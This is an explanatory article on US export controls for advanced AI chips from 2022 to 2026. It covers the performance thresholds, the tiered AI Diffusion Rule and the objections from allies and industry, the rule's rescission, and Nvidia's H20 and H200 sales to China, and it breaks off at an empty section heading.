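# Global Reactions to US Restrictions on AI Computing Exports

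## What the United States restricts, and the arguments for and against

US chip controls require a licence to send advanced AI chips, or the means of making them, to certain countries or companies, or for certain uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The first set, in October 2022, targeted China. Later ones covered other countries under a US arms embargo, Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, the memory that AI chips need to run at full speed and, since November 2026, computing that customers rent in foreign data centres. Most are unilateral controls, which the United States imposed without the agreement of other supplier countries. Governments and companies still disagree over whether the controls keep dangerous capability from adversaries or mostly break up supply chains and research ties.

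### Why AI needs so many chips

An AI model is a long series of mathematical operations whose results depend on numerical settings called weights. Before training, the output is close to meaningless. Training means feeding the model huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting the weights until the output improves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) states that the computing power leading developers use for their largest models has grown by many orders of magnitude in a decade and still grows severalfold each year.

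No single chip can do that work in a useful time, so developers join tens of thousands of them into a cluster. In June 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had about 230,000 Nvidia chips in its Colossus fleet, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a think-tank paper critical of chip sales to China. Running a finished model (inference) also takes chips, and more of them as models reason at greater length or work as agents. Processor speed usually limits training, while inference is usually limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can fetch data. This is why AI chips carry stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor, and why the controls later targeted memory separately.

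No country does all of this alone. Nvidia and AMD design their chips in the United States, and TSMC makes the most advanced ones in Taiwan. The machines in TSMC's factories come largely from Dutch, Japanese and American firms, and most high-bandwidth memory comes from South Korea. According to *AI Chart Weekly* (2025), a research note from the bank MUFG, the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan together have "enormous advantages" in chip software, design, equipment and high-end manufacturing. Data centres are more scattered, since a company can build one wherever it finds power, land and permission. The early steps of the chain therefore give a few governments great leverage over who gets computing power, but buyers can look for data centres in many places to get round the restrictions.

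### How a control works

A licence is permission from BIS for a particular transaction. Exporters may still be able to sell a chip that needs one, depending largely on the review policy. BIS usually approves applications under a presumption of approval and rejects them under a presumption of denial. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application.

To decide which chips need a licence, BIS relies mainly on total processing performance (TPP): the operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Take Nvidia's H200, a chip from 2024. It performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is

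$$1{,}979 \times 8 = 15{,}832.$$

The H200 runs half as fast on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit numbers, so multiplying speed by bit length gives the same score for both. This keeps a chip from scoring higher merely because it works with shorter, less precise numbers. MUFG lists the H200 at 15,800 and the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to fit under the American limits, at 2,400.

The limits date from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A data-centre chip falls into the strictest class if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its "performance density", roughly TPP per square millimetre of processor, is at least 5.92. The bureau added the density test because buyers could otherwise wire a larger number of small chips into an equally powerful cluster. The H200's TPP is more than three times the first TPP threshold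 and almost ten times the second.

The restrictions depend as much on a chip's destination as on its capabilities. Country Group D:5 is the US list of arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China but names Macau separately, so the phrase "D:5 or Macau" recurs throughout the rules.

Most of these chips never enter the United States. BIS controls them through the foreign direct product rule, under which the US claims authority over goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. A Taiwanese factory that uses American machines may therefore need an American licence to ship a chip to Shanghai. One commenter on the 2022 controls said that a foreign manufacturer now has to find out whether a customer is on a particular US list, whether a chip will end up in China, and whether it will be put into a supercomputer there. BIS agreed that it had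 increased the burden on foreign companies and offered a model certificate to help them.

Remote access, the use of chips in a data centre over a network without possessing them, is hard to regulate under a system like this. Export law traditionally applies when an object crosses a border, and none does when a company in Beijing rents a server in Malaysia. After a commenter on the first rule pointed this out, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied in October 2023 that it was "also concerned" and asked the public for ideas. McQue (2026) reported for the broadcaster NPR, in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, that Chinese companies could still use advanced chips this way in the autumn of 2026.

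### The rules since October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted China's ability to buy advanced AI chips, develop supercomputers and make advanced chips. Its announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), set thresholds for factories in China at 16 or 14 nanometres or below for logic chips, with separate thresholds for two kinds of memory. Licence applications to supply Chinese-owned plants that met these thresholds faced a presumption of denial, while applications to supply foreign-owned plants were reviewed case by case.

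BIS issued the second round a year later, effective 17 November 2023. It set the new thresholds described above after learning that some chips outside the original limits could train AI models almost as well as the controlled ones. Press reports had also described Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the new rules applied a presumption of denial to advanced chips going to all 22 arms-embargoed countries and Macau. They also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in one of those places.

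The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a rule effective 2 December 2024. The rationale is that a country cannot build competitive AI chips without fast memory, even if it can make the processors.

The AI Diffusion Rule followed in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It sorted countries into tiers of access to AI chips and, for the first time, also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. Exporters were to comply from 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It left the text in the regulations for another year and a half.

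On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its policy towards China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to sell chips with a TPP below 21,000, including the H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to several conditions. The change covered only users located in China and Macau. Applications to sell the same chips to a Chinese company's branch in Singapore, for example, still faced a presumption of denial. BIS had been worried about foreign subsidiaries since 2023, which helps explain the difference.

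BIS also addressed those subsidiaries in guidance issued on Sunday, 31 May 2026. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 requirement on Chinese-owned companies abroad to a different section of the regulations, as part of its new worldwide licence requirement. When the government stopped enforcing that rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed with it. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the agency answered that it had not. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Country Group D:5 or Macau, wherever the company itself is. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) interprets this as resolving an ambiguity without creating a new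 obligation.

The practical burden falls on sellers, who must trace a customer's ownership up to the ultimate owner. BIS added that "bona fide" data-centre operators did not have to stop using or servicing chips they already had, "until further notice". Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) pointed out in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that BIS did not define "bona fide". They also describe confusion over the 2025 announcement of non-enforcement. On 12 May the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, had found that the announcement was itself legally a rule and could not formally take effect until Congress received it.

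The guidance dealt with who owns the buyer, so a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could still buy chips and rent them to Chinese customers. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 covers that arrangement. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), its main provisions require a licence for chips bound for data centres that provide significant computing to companies from D:5 countries or Macau, add new licensing for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and formally rescind most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule's stated purpose is to stop buyers from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing limits on physical shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

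### The security argument

American officials have given three aims for all this: to deny chips to foreign armed forces, to slow a rival's frontier AI, and to prevent misuse of AI by anyone. They often run the three together. But a rule can serve one aim and do nothing for another, and the evidence that would settle the matter differs from aim to aim. What the aims share is a chain of premises about the chips themselves:

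1. The dangerous capability needs many advanced chips. A steady link between computing power and what models can do supports this. A developer that matched the best models with a small fraction of the hardware would weaken it.
2. The target cannot get equivalent chips elsewhere. IFP estimated in December 2025 that China's output of AI chips would come to 1–4% of US production in 2025 and 1–2% in 2026. Chinese factories turning out comparable chips in large volumes would undo the premise, and one impressive prototype would not.
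3. The controls hold. Diversion, the passing of controlled chips to a buyer or country without a licence to receive them, has to stay small relative to what the target needs. Smuggling prosecutions are awkward evidence here, because they show both that chips leak and that somebody is catching the leaks. An estimate of the controlled chips actually at work in Chinese data centres would tell far more.

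The military aim has the longest official record. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the first rule, Alan Estevez, who then ran the agency, said his goal was to keep sensitive technologies from China's "military, intelligence, and security services". BIS listed the uses it had in mind: weapons of mass destruction, faster and more accurate military decisions, planning and logistics, and autonomous military systems. The military argument assumes that such chips make a real difference to armed forces and that officials cannot reliably allow civilian sales while blocking military ones. To support the second assumption, BIS cites military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of putting civilian technology at the service of the armed forces.

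The military argument is more open to dispute. One commenter on the 2022 rule cited research that China's military systems run mostly on older, domestically made chips. BIS partly conceded the point but based its argument on the most advanced weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, and on the supercomputers that help design them. Procurement records showing that weapons laboratories use controlled chips would support BIS, as would documented transfers from civilian buyers to the army. The argument would be weaker if China's military kept modernising at the same pace with domestic parts. A weapons laboratory probably needs far fewer chips than a company training a frontier model, so an army could get enough from a leak too small to matter commercially.

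The second aim, slowing a rival's frontier AI, depends on limiting total computing power, so controls can still work even if some chips get through. Officials stated this aim openly at the start. Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022) records that, in a briefing on 13 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tied the new rules to a goal that Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had set the month before: to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. Sullivan contrasted this with the earlier policy of staying a couple of generations ahead. By January 2026 the wording had softened. BIS wrote that its conditions on sales to China should ensure that Chinese computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States", a standard that even a very small US lead would meet.

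IFP calculated that with no AI chip exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China would. More computing power allows more experiments, more companies at the frontier and more copies of a model at work, and the advantage could compound if AI speeds up AI research. This argument assumes that a computing gap leads to a capability gap, which needs testing. The assumption gains support if the distance between the best American and Chinese models grows with the hardware gap, and loses support if Chinese models stay a few months behind regardless. Even a lasting capability gap would improve security only if the United States used the time for something, which depends on American policy and can't be determined from chip counts.

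The White House stated the third aim most plainly in January 2025, when it presented the AI Diffusion Rule. It warned that powerful AI "in the wrong hands" could help develop weapons of mass destruction, support offensive cyber operations and aid human-rights abuses such as mass surveillance, according to Law Society Gazette's *Tougher US AI chip-export rules concern EU* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in the rule that a model trained on chemical or biological data, for example, could supply protocols and troubleshooting that let non-experts make such weapons cheaply.

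The link to chips is weakest here. Mass surveillance by a state requires hardware, and withholding chips may raise its cost. Terrorist groups and criminal gangs, however, do not train frontier models. They use models that others have trained, either through a paid service or by running an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Chip controls affect these groups only indirectly, by reducing the number of developers who could release a dangerous model without safeguards. Cases in which a lack of computing power stopped an attacker would support the premise, while cases in which attackers used freely available models would weaken it. The AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights addressed finished models more directly, though it exempted open-weight ones. The government never enforced the control and rescinded it in November 2026.

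### The opposing argument

BIS received 43 public comments on its first rule and published the objections, with its replies, in its October 2023 rule. The comments include all the main arguments against the controls: that suppliers lose revenue, buyers look for substitutes, partners lose trust, rivals retaliate, and research becomes divided.

Chip companies pay for their next design largely out of sales of the last one. A commenter argued that American firms reinvest their earnings from China in research and development, and so stay ahead of Chinese and other competitors. BIS agreed that trade with China mattered and said that it had kept the controls focused for that reason. Lost Chinese sales alone do not prove the commenter right, because a ban costs the seller little if other customers will buy every chip the factories can make. IFP argues that when supply is short, chips made for China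 displace better ones for the United States and its allies. Unsold chips, or research budgets that shrink after a ban, would be much stronger evidence for the commenter's argument.

The two sides disagree most directly about substitution. Commenters told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that the 2022 rule had already given "a significant boost" to China's own suppliers of materials, and that foreign manufacturers would begin designing American parts out of their products to escape the foreign direct product rule. BIS accepted that Chinese firms might fill gaps in the market, but replied that it had picked "gateway" items that China needed and could not make, and that it would keep watch.

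Both arguments depend on how long substitution takes. If it takes many years, the controls are effective and American firms may still win their customers back. If it takes two or three, the United States gives up the market for little gain in security. The evidence is hard to interpret because China was pursuing self-sufficiency before October 2022 and, in IFP's view, would continue to do so however many chips it could buy. Growth in Chinese chip production is therefore not enough to support the claim that the controls speed up substitution. Stronger evidence would be a sharp acceleration after each new control, Chinese chipmakers winning customers in third countries, or foreign products advertised as free of US technology. The claim would be weaker if Chinese buyers remained eager for Nvidia chips whenever the rules allowed them.

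A unilateral control works only as long as other suppliers do not step in, and one commenter warned that Washington would struggle to keep its lead if it pursued an approach that "alienates allies and trading partners". Another proposed that if BIS could not persuade allies to adopt similar controls, it should license civilian sales of anything that buyers could readily get from non-American suppliers. BIS did not adopt that proposal. It said it shared the worry about unilateral controls and would submit the new items to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of some forty countries that coordinates export controls by consensus. The premise that partners lose trust would be weaker if allied governments willingly wrote matching rules, and stronger if allies paid extra for sovereign computing (AI capacity that a country owns or governs so as not to depend on foreign suppliers) and gave American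 unpredictability as the reason.

BIS offered little argument about retaliation. A commenter feared that the controls "could boomerang" if China answered with trade restrictions of its own, and the agency replied that such concerns "cannot deter" it from protecting national security. It put security first without settling how much harm retaliation could do. Counter-controls, the export restrictions or similar measures that a government takes in response to another country's controls, are easy to observe, but their cause is harder to establish because China and the United States have also been fighting over tariffs. The clearest evidence for the commenter's concern would be a measure that China imposed soon after a chip rule, citing the rule as its reason, and that then stopped production somewhere. Restrictions that China had prepared earlier, or that it traded away for something unrelated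 to chips, would be weaker evidence.

The last premise concerns people more than goods. The 2022 rule restricted what US citizens and residents could do to support advanced chip-making in China, and a commenter predicted "a chilling effect" on joint work with Chinese universities and on the recruitment of Chinese students. The Bureau of Industry and Security responded by stating in the regulations that this restriction does not cover published information or fundamental research. That exemption may not be enough, because another commenter had observed that organisations without specialist lawyers tend to "over-comply", dropping lawful activity when they cannot tell what the rules allow. University departments are likely to do the same. Comparing the number of joint US–Chinese papers in chip design and AI with the number in fields outside the rules could test this. A fall in the controlled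 fields alone, beginning after October 2022, would suggest that the controls were responsible. A general decline that began earlier would suggest other causes, such as visas, the pandemic or the wider dispute between the two governments.

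## The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 and the objections of allies

The earlier chip controls named the countries and companies that needed a licence. The AI Diffusion Rule instead required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to any country, and then made exceptions. Some buyers got nearly unrestricted access and others got a quota, while arms-embargoed countries remained shut out. Many of the countries with a quota were friendly to the United States, including more than half of the EU's member states.

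The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the rule's worldwide reach by pointing to Chinese companies that had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. The bureau had based its 2022 and 2023 rules on the judgement that even a few advanced chips could help a hostile army or intelligence service. The new rule instead dealt with clusters large enough to train a frontier model, which the bureau wanted built only where it considered theft and diversion unlikely.

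### Three tiers

The United States and 18 partners made up what commentators soon called Tier 1. The partners were Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten EU members: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. BIS gave two criteria for the list. The government had to have measures against diversion, and the country needed an "ecosystem" in which firms would use advanced AI to further interests they shared with the United States. The second criterion is loose enough to justify almost any list, unlike the first, which anyone can check against a country's laws.

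A company headquartered in Tier 1 could buy chips for use there without a licence if it first signed a certificate. The buyer promised in the certificate not to pass the chips to a company from outside the tier without BIS's permission, and not to rent such a company enough computing power to train a frontier model. Tier 3 was Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5, where the existing restrictions did not change.

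All other countries were in Tier 2, and a buyer there had three ways to get chips. It could order them without a licence, up to a small yearly limit per buyer. It could apply for an ordinary licence, which BIS would normally approve until the country reached its cap for 2025–2027, and would refuse after that. Or, if it ran data centres, it could apply to become a "national validated end user", an operator that BIS had vetted and that had its own, much larger allowance. A government that gave Washington security assurances could have its national cap raised by up to 100%.

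### What a middle-tier country could import

The rule expressed all these limits in TPP. Dividing the national cap by the TPP of Nvidia's H200 turns it into chips:

$$\frac{790{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 49{,}900$$

Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's summary, also puts the limit at about 50,000 high-end chips. The other limits can be converted to chip counts in the same way.

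| Route for a middle-tier country | Limit in the rule (TPP) | Equivalent in H200 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | about 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, whole country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | about 49,900 |
| The same, with full government assurances | 1.58 billion | about 99,800 |
| Approved national operator, per company per country, by 2027 | 5.064 billion | about 319,900 |

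Because the limits were in TPP, a newer chip with twice the H200's performance would halve every number in the last column.

The national cap of 50,000 chips over three years was low for a whole country. xAI alone had more than four times as many by mid-2025. But the other parts of the scheme were more generous. Small orders did not count towards the cap, so ten universities that each bought the maximum every year could have brought in another 51,000 chips by the end of 2027. A single approved operator could have installed more than six times the cap, and a country could have several such operators. BIS's question-and-answer page, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), confirms that operators' allowances were separate from the national one.

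Approval would have required, among other things, meeting the US government's strictest general security standard for cloud services, checking staff and suppliers, and reporting any business with governments or armed forces in D:5 countries. The allowance started at about 40,000 chips for the first quarter of 2025 and rose each quarter until 2027. BIS set the figures so that an approved operator would always be about twelve months, or one generation, behind the cluster size needed for the most advanced models.

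Large cloud companies from Tier 1 could get a "universal" approval to build data centres almost anywhere outside Tier 3, but they had to keep at least 75% of their computing power in Tier 1 and could put no more than 7% in any one other country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. Chips installed under this approval did not count against the host country's cap. A middle-tier country could therefore have hosted plenty of AI computing while owning little of it, since American firms were the most likely to have so much computing power that 7% of it would be a large amount.

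### The control on finished models

The rule would have required developers to get a licence before exporting the weights of a closed model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. BIS would have applied a presumption of denial to destinations outside Tier 1, reasoning that a thief who obtained the weights once could copy them indefinitely. It used the foreign direct product rule to claim the same authority over models that foreign companies trained on chips made with US technology. Companies headquartered in Tier 1 could still have stored weights in most other countries if they met set security conditions. The rule did not restrict customers' use of the models over the internet.

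The control would probably have narrowed over time. BIS exempted open-weight models and any closed model less capable than the best open-weight one, because there is little reason to steal a model when a better one can be downloaded for free. In January 2025 the agency knew of no open-weight model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Each time a developer in China or elsewhere released a stronger open-weight model, more closed models would have become exempt from the licence requirement.

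### The European objections

The European Commission replied the day the United States adopted the rule. The commissioners for technology and trade argued in the *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* that it was in America's interest to sell the EU advanced chips "without limitations". They called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". They had already raised their concerns with the outgoing Biden administration and looked forward to talking to the next one.

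The two commissioners did not address BIS's reasoning that chips could be stolen or diverted anywhere, even from a vetted buyer in an allied country with strong export controls. On that view, the tiers ranked countries by degree of risk. But this makes the sorting harder to defend, because BIS then needed a reason to think chips were less safe in Portugal than in Spain.

Seventeen of the 27 EU member states were in Tier 2: Austria, Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal and all thirteen countries that have joined since 2004. Members of the European Parliament put an oral question to the Commission about this, for debate on 11 February 2025. According to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), a briefing for that debate, they argued that the tiers seriously challenged the single market and put the EU's common approach to AI at risk. The debate could put pressure on the Commission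 but could not produce a formal position of the Parliament, because the procedure did not provide for a resolution.

The text of the rule supports the single-market objection more fully than the list of countries alone would. A company headquartered in Warsaw could not have used the Tier 1 exemption even for a data centre in Berlin, because the exemption depended on both the buyer's headquarters and the chips' destination. A German company that bought chips under the exemption could not have transferred them to a Polish one without American permission, and a German cloud company with universal approval could have placed at most 7% of its computing power in Poland. A foreign government would thus have restricted business within the EU. BIS might have answered that member states share one export control regulation but enforce it separately, and not equally well. That would be a reason to review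 each country's enforcement, but such a review seems unlikely to have divided the EU so neatly by date of accession.

The case that the caps did practical harm is weaker, at least for the first few years. In *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), written within days of the rule, the Polish Institute of International Affairs, a think tank in Warsaw, estimated that Poland had around 5,000 advanced AI chips, mostly in universities and research centres. That was a tenth of the 50,000 the country could buy under the cap by the end of 2027, before any increase for government assurances. BIS was also to count only exports made after the rule took effect, so the chips already in Poland would apparently not have used up any of the quota. The institute concluded that the short-term effects were minor and that 50,000 chips would probably be enough to train an effective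 generative model.

Its worries were about the longer term. Fifty thousand chips would not be enough for a private Polish company to build a leading model, so Poland might have to import the best ones, and the limits on Tier 1 companies would discourage them from building data centres there. BIS would probably not have disputed this, since it wrote that the quotas would let middle-tier countries develop any model "short of the frontier", and the purpose was to prevent those countries from developing frontier models. The disagreement was over whether an ally like Poland should be one of them.

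PISM also found it unclear how the United States would stop people from setting up fictitious companies to place many small orders. The rule required sellers to ship directly to the final owner, which had to certify its total purchases for the year. This would have caught a buyer who spread its orders over several sellers, but it would have done much less to stop someone with ten companies, each of which could truthfully certify that it was under the limit.

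### Switzerland, Israel, India and Singapore

Several of America's close partners outside the EU were also in the middle tier. PISM called the omission of Israel and Switzerland from Tier 1 questionable and thought the official criteria did not clearly explain it. *Computational Resource Control*, an analysis from MP-IDSA, a research institute funded by India's defence ministry, was sharper, pointing out that the rule put Singapore, which it described as a trusted US ally, in the same tier as Yemen. The rule gave both countries the same initial cap of 790 million TPP. India, with 1.4 billion people, had the same cap as Malta. BIS did not adjust the caps for population or the size of the economy, and a government could get more only by negotiating assurances or through operators that passed the American review.

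Singapore complicates the critics' case, though. In its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, BIS named it as one of five countries with a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". A country can be a good security partner and still be a busy trading hub through which chips are diverted. The tiers did not separate these two considerations, so friendly governments had reason to read a judgement about diversion as a judgement about loyalty.

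### The industry's case against the rule

American companies began campaigning against the rule before BIS published it. Early in January 2025 Ken Glueck, an executive vice-president at the cloud company Oracle, wrote in a blog post that the planned rule would shrink the global market for American chip firms by 80% and hand that market to Chinese competitors. On the day of the announcement Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice-president for government affairs, complained that the administration had drafted the rule in secret and that it would control technology already common in gaming computers. John Neuffer, head of the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents US chip companies, objected that the government was rushing out such a large change days before a new president took office, without meaningful input from industry. The SIA then filed formal comments with BIS, *SIA Comments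 on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025), which presented American leadership in chips as a source of national security in itself. The industry's argument about lost sales rests on that premise.

The complaint about consultation is justified. BIS issued an interim final rule, a type of regulation that takes effect before the public has commented on it. The public had until 15 May 2025 to comment, the same day most companies had to start complying.

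Critics complained that the rule was too complex, and the Trump administration later adopted this objection. A seller with customers in several countries would have had to add up the total processing performance (TPP) of every order, apply for licences country by country, attach firm purchase orders, and work out which of several exceptions applied. In most cases, it would have had to ship within a year of getting the licence. An operator with universal approval would have had to give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new data centre.

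Finkle's point about gaming computers is weaker, because BIS widened an existing exception so that chips not designed or marketed for data centres could go without a licence to every country outside Tier 3. Glueck was writing about a draft, but his figure of 80% is hard to reconcile with the published text. One can get near 80% by counting countries but apparently not by counting likely sales, since the United States and its 18 partners, which include most of the richest buyers, remained nearly unrestricted, and the approved operators elsewhere had large allowances.

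Whether buyers would have turned to Chinese suppliers depends on how many comparable chips China could have exported during the three years of the caps. If IFP's estimate of Chinese output at a few per cent of American production is about right, there would have been little to buy in the short run. The longer-run worry is more serious, because a government that expects Washington to ration its chips has a reason to keep a second supplier in business, even one with worse chips.

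### The defence of worldwide licensing

BIS gave the main defence of the rule in its own explanation of it. It argued, first, that controls covering only listed countries encourage diversion, because buyers can set up subsidiaries in unlisted ones, whereas a worldwide requirement lets BIS examine any suspicious sale and see where the chips are, who owns them and what they are for. Second, BIS wanted the largest clusters, where companies train frontier models, to be in countries it trusted, partly so that there would be time to understand the risks of each generation of models before it spread.

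The first argument is a good reason for licensing or reporting, but it does little to support the caps, because the 40,000th chip in Portugal is not obviously easier to smuggle than the 400,000th in Germany. The caps make sense only under the second argument, which assumes that a frontier model trained in Austria or Switzerland would threaten American security in a way that one trained in Italy would not. BIS did not make that case for particular countries. PISM also suspected a commercial motive and found protectionist themes in the official reasoning, such as the wish to see American products used to develop AI. The rule that American cloud companies keep half of their computing power in the United States is consistent with that motive, although BIS could equally defend it as a security measure.

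Nobody can check these predictions against experience, because the caps were never enforced. BIS started counting exports against them on 13 January 2025 and published a dashboard of each country's progress toward its cap, which it last updated on 10 February.

### How the rule ended

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes BIS calling it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promising a "much simpler rule" in its place. The department also accepted the allies' main grievance, criticising the rule for damaging relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to second-tier status.

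The same day, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, BIS warned industry that using advanced Chinese chips, including certain models in Huawei's Ascend line, risked violating US export controls and could lead to fines or imprisonment. The administration was dropping the quotas, which the industry had argued would drive foreign customers to Huawei, while threatening penalties for customers who still turned to Huawei.

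Formally rescinding the rule took much longer. The department had published two versions of its announcement, one describing the rescission as "announced" and the other as "initiated", and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) what the legal position was. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the department replied in January 2026 that it had only begun the process and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO agreed that the rescission was not yet final, so its finding that Congress should have received the announcement applied only to the decision not to enforce the rule.

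On 26 February 2026, BIS sent its first attempt to replace the Diffusion Rule, a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation", to the White House office that reviews regulations. It withdrew the rule on 13 March, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported. The government's published agenda had described the plan as a partial rescission with a "more streamlined framework" to follow. Meanwhile, the existing text still required licences for exports worldwide, and exporters relied on BIS's promise not to enforce it, which BIS could in principle have withdrawn.

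The November 2026 rule removed most of the Diffusion Rule's text. Morrison Foerster lists the control on model weights and several licence exceptions among the deletions, and notes that BIS restored the earlier licence requirements for particular groups of countries. BIS kept two provisions. The first, which BIS wrote to spare supply chains, is an exception that lets private companies outside the arms-embargoed countries receive controlled chips to develop, manufacture or store such products. The second is the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, even though most destinations no longer need a licence. A later administration would therefore already have the jurisdiction to bring back quotas.

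### The chip terms of the EU–US trade deal

The EU never negotiated Tier 1 status for the seventeen members left out of it, because the tiers had stopped mattering by May 2025. Chips came up again that summer in tariff talks. In a joint statement of 21 August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres. It also committed to working with the United States to adopt and maintain security requirements in line with American ones, to keep the technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". The United States promised to try to facilitate the exports once those requirements were in place.

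This is roughly the bargain that the AI Diffusion Rule had offered middle-tier governments, more chips in return for security assurances, but it treats the EU as a single partner. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, the $40 billion would buy about 1.3 million chips, compared with about 850,000 under the old caps for all seventeen countries combined.

It is unclear whether the two sides have carried out these terms. The statement is not legally binding, and it set no deadline for the purchases or method of counting them. Most of the buyers would be companies and computing centres that may well have chosen Nvidia anyway, so even a large total would not show that the deal caused the purchases. The security commitment is even vaguer, because the statement did not specify which American requirements the EU should match. The American promise has mattered little so far, because EU members are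 not among the five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026 and ordinary sales to European buyers no longer face a national cap.

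## Nvidia's sales of H20 and H200 chips to China

The US never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule's quotas on friendly countries, but it repeatedly changed which chips Nvidia could sell to China. It stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, allowed them again that summer, and then approved sales of the much more powerful H200. By then the Chinese government was restricting purchases, and in November 2026 Nvidia announced it was no longer shipping the H200 to China.

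### A chip built to stay under the limits

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after BIS tightened its limits in October 2023. The chip's TPP is about 2,400, half the main threshold. Nvidia used the same large processor as in its H100 but disabled many of the computing units, which also kept the performance density low, at about 2.9 (2,400 divided by roughly 814 square millimetres) against a limit of 5.92. Neither limit applied to memory, so Nvidia could give the H20 plenty of it.

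| Chip | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | about 2,400 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB per second |
| H200 | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB per second |
| B300 | about 60,000 | 288 GB | 8 TB per second |

The memory figures come from Nvidia's published specifications. The B300 is the top chip of the Blackwell generation, which remains under US export controls. By November 2026 Nvidia had begun shipping Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin.

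The H200 has more than six times the H20's TPP but only 1.2 times its memory bandwidth, so the H20 comes much closer to the H200 in inference than in training. Approving the H200 therefore mostly gave China more capacity for training.

### The ban and the revenue share

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (how fast it exchanges data with other chips), or a combination of the two. This closed the gap Nvidia had used.

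The policy changed again within months. Fortune (2025) reported that the government began issuing H20 licences in July, and that in August the administration announced a plan to let Nvidia and its rival AMD sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers in return for 15% of the proceeds. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors that the government had not published a regulation requiring the payment. The payment seems to have done little for security, since it did not reduce any risk from China having the H20. The US Constitution also forbids taxes on exports, which made the arrangement legally doubtful.

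Nvidia earned only about $60 million under the H20 licences, so a 15% share would have come to $9 million. In Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025), Kress said that "sizable purchase orders never materialized" and blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China.

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. This time the government collected its share as a 25% import tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia has to pay the tariff when they enter the United States for an inspection that the licence requires before they go to China.

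### The conditions of the January 2026 rule

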